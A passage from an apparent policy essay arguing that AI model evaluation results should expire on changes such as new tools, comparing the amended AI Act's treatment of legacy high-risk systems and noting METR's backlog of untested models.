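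That calculation does not apply to a model already in use, because its abilities don't keep doubling. Its evaluation result should instead expire when something changes, as in the hospital's request, and giving the model a new tool should count as a change. The amended AI Act uses a similar criterion for a different purpose. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems meant for public authorities. An employer could therefore keep using an old recruitment tool for years without the Act requiring a new assessment. Better scaffolding might not count as a significant design change, so a deployer that wants a retest should list in its contract the events that trigger one.

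Short expiry dates create a backlog of tests. METR does not promise to test every important model, and when it added its warning about 16 hours, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models it had not yet measured. If every result lasted only three months, evaluators might spend all their time renewing old results. A regulator should therefore decide what happens when a result lapses before a new one is ready. It could let the old result stand for a few more months for an office drafting assistant, but require a hospital to switch off an agent with access to its records until someone has tested it again.
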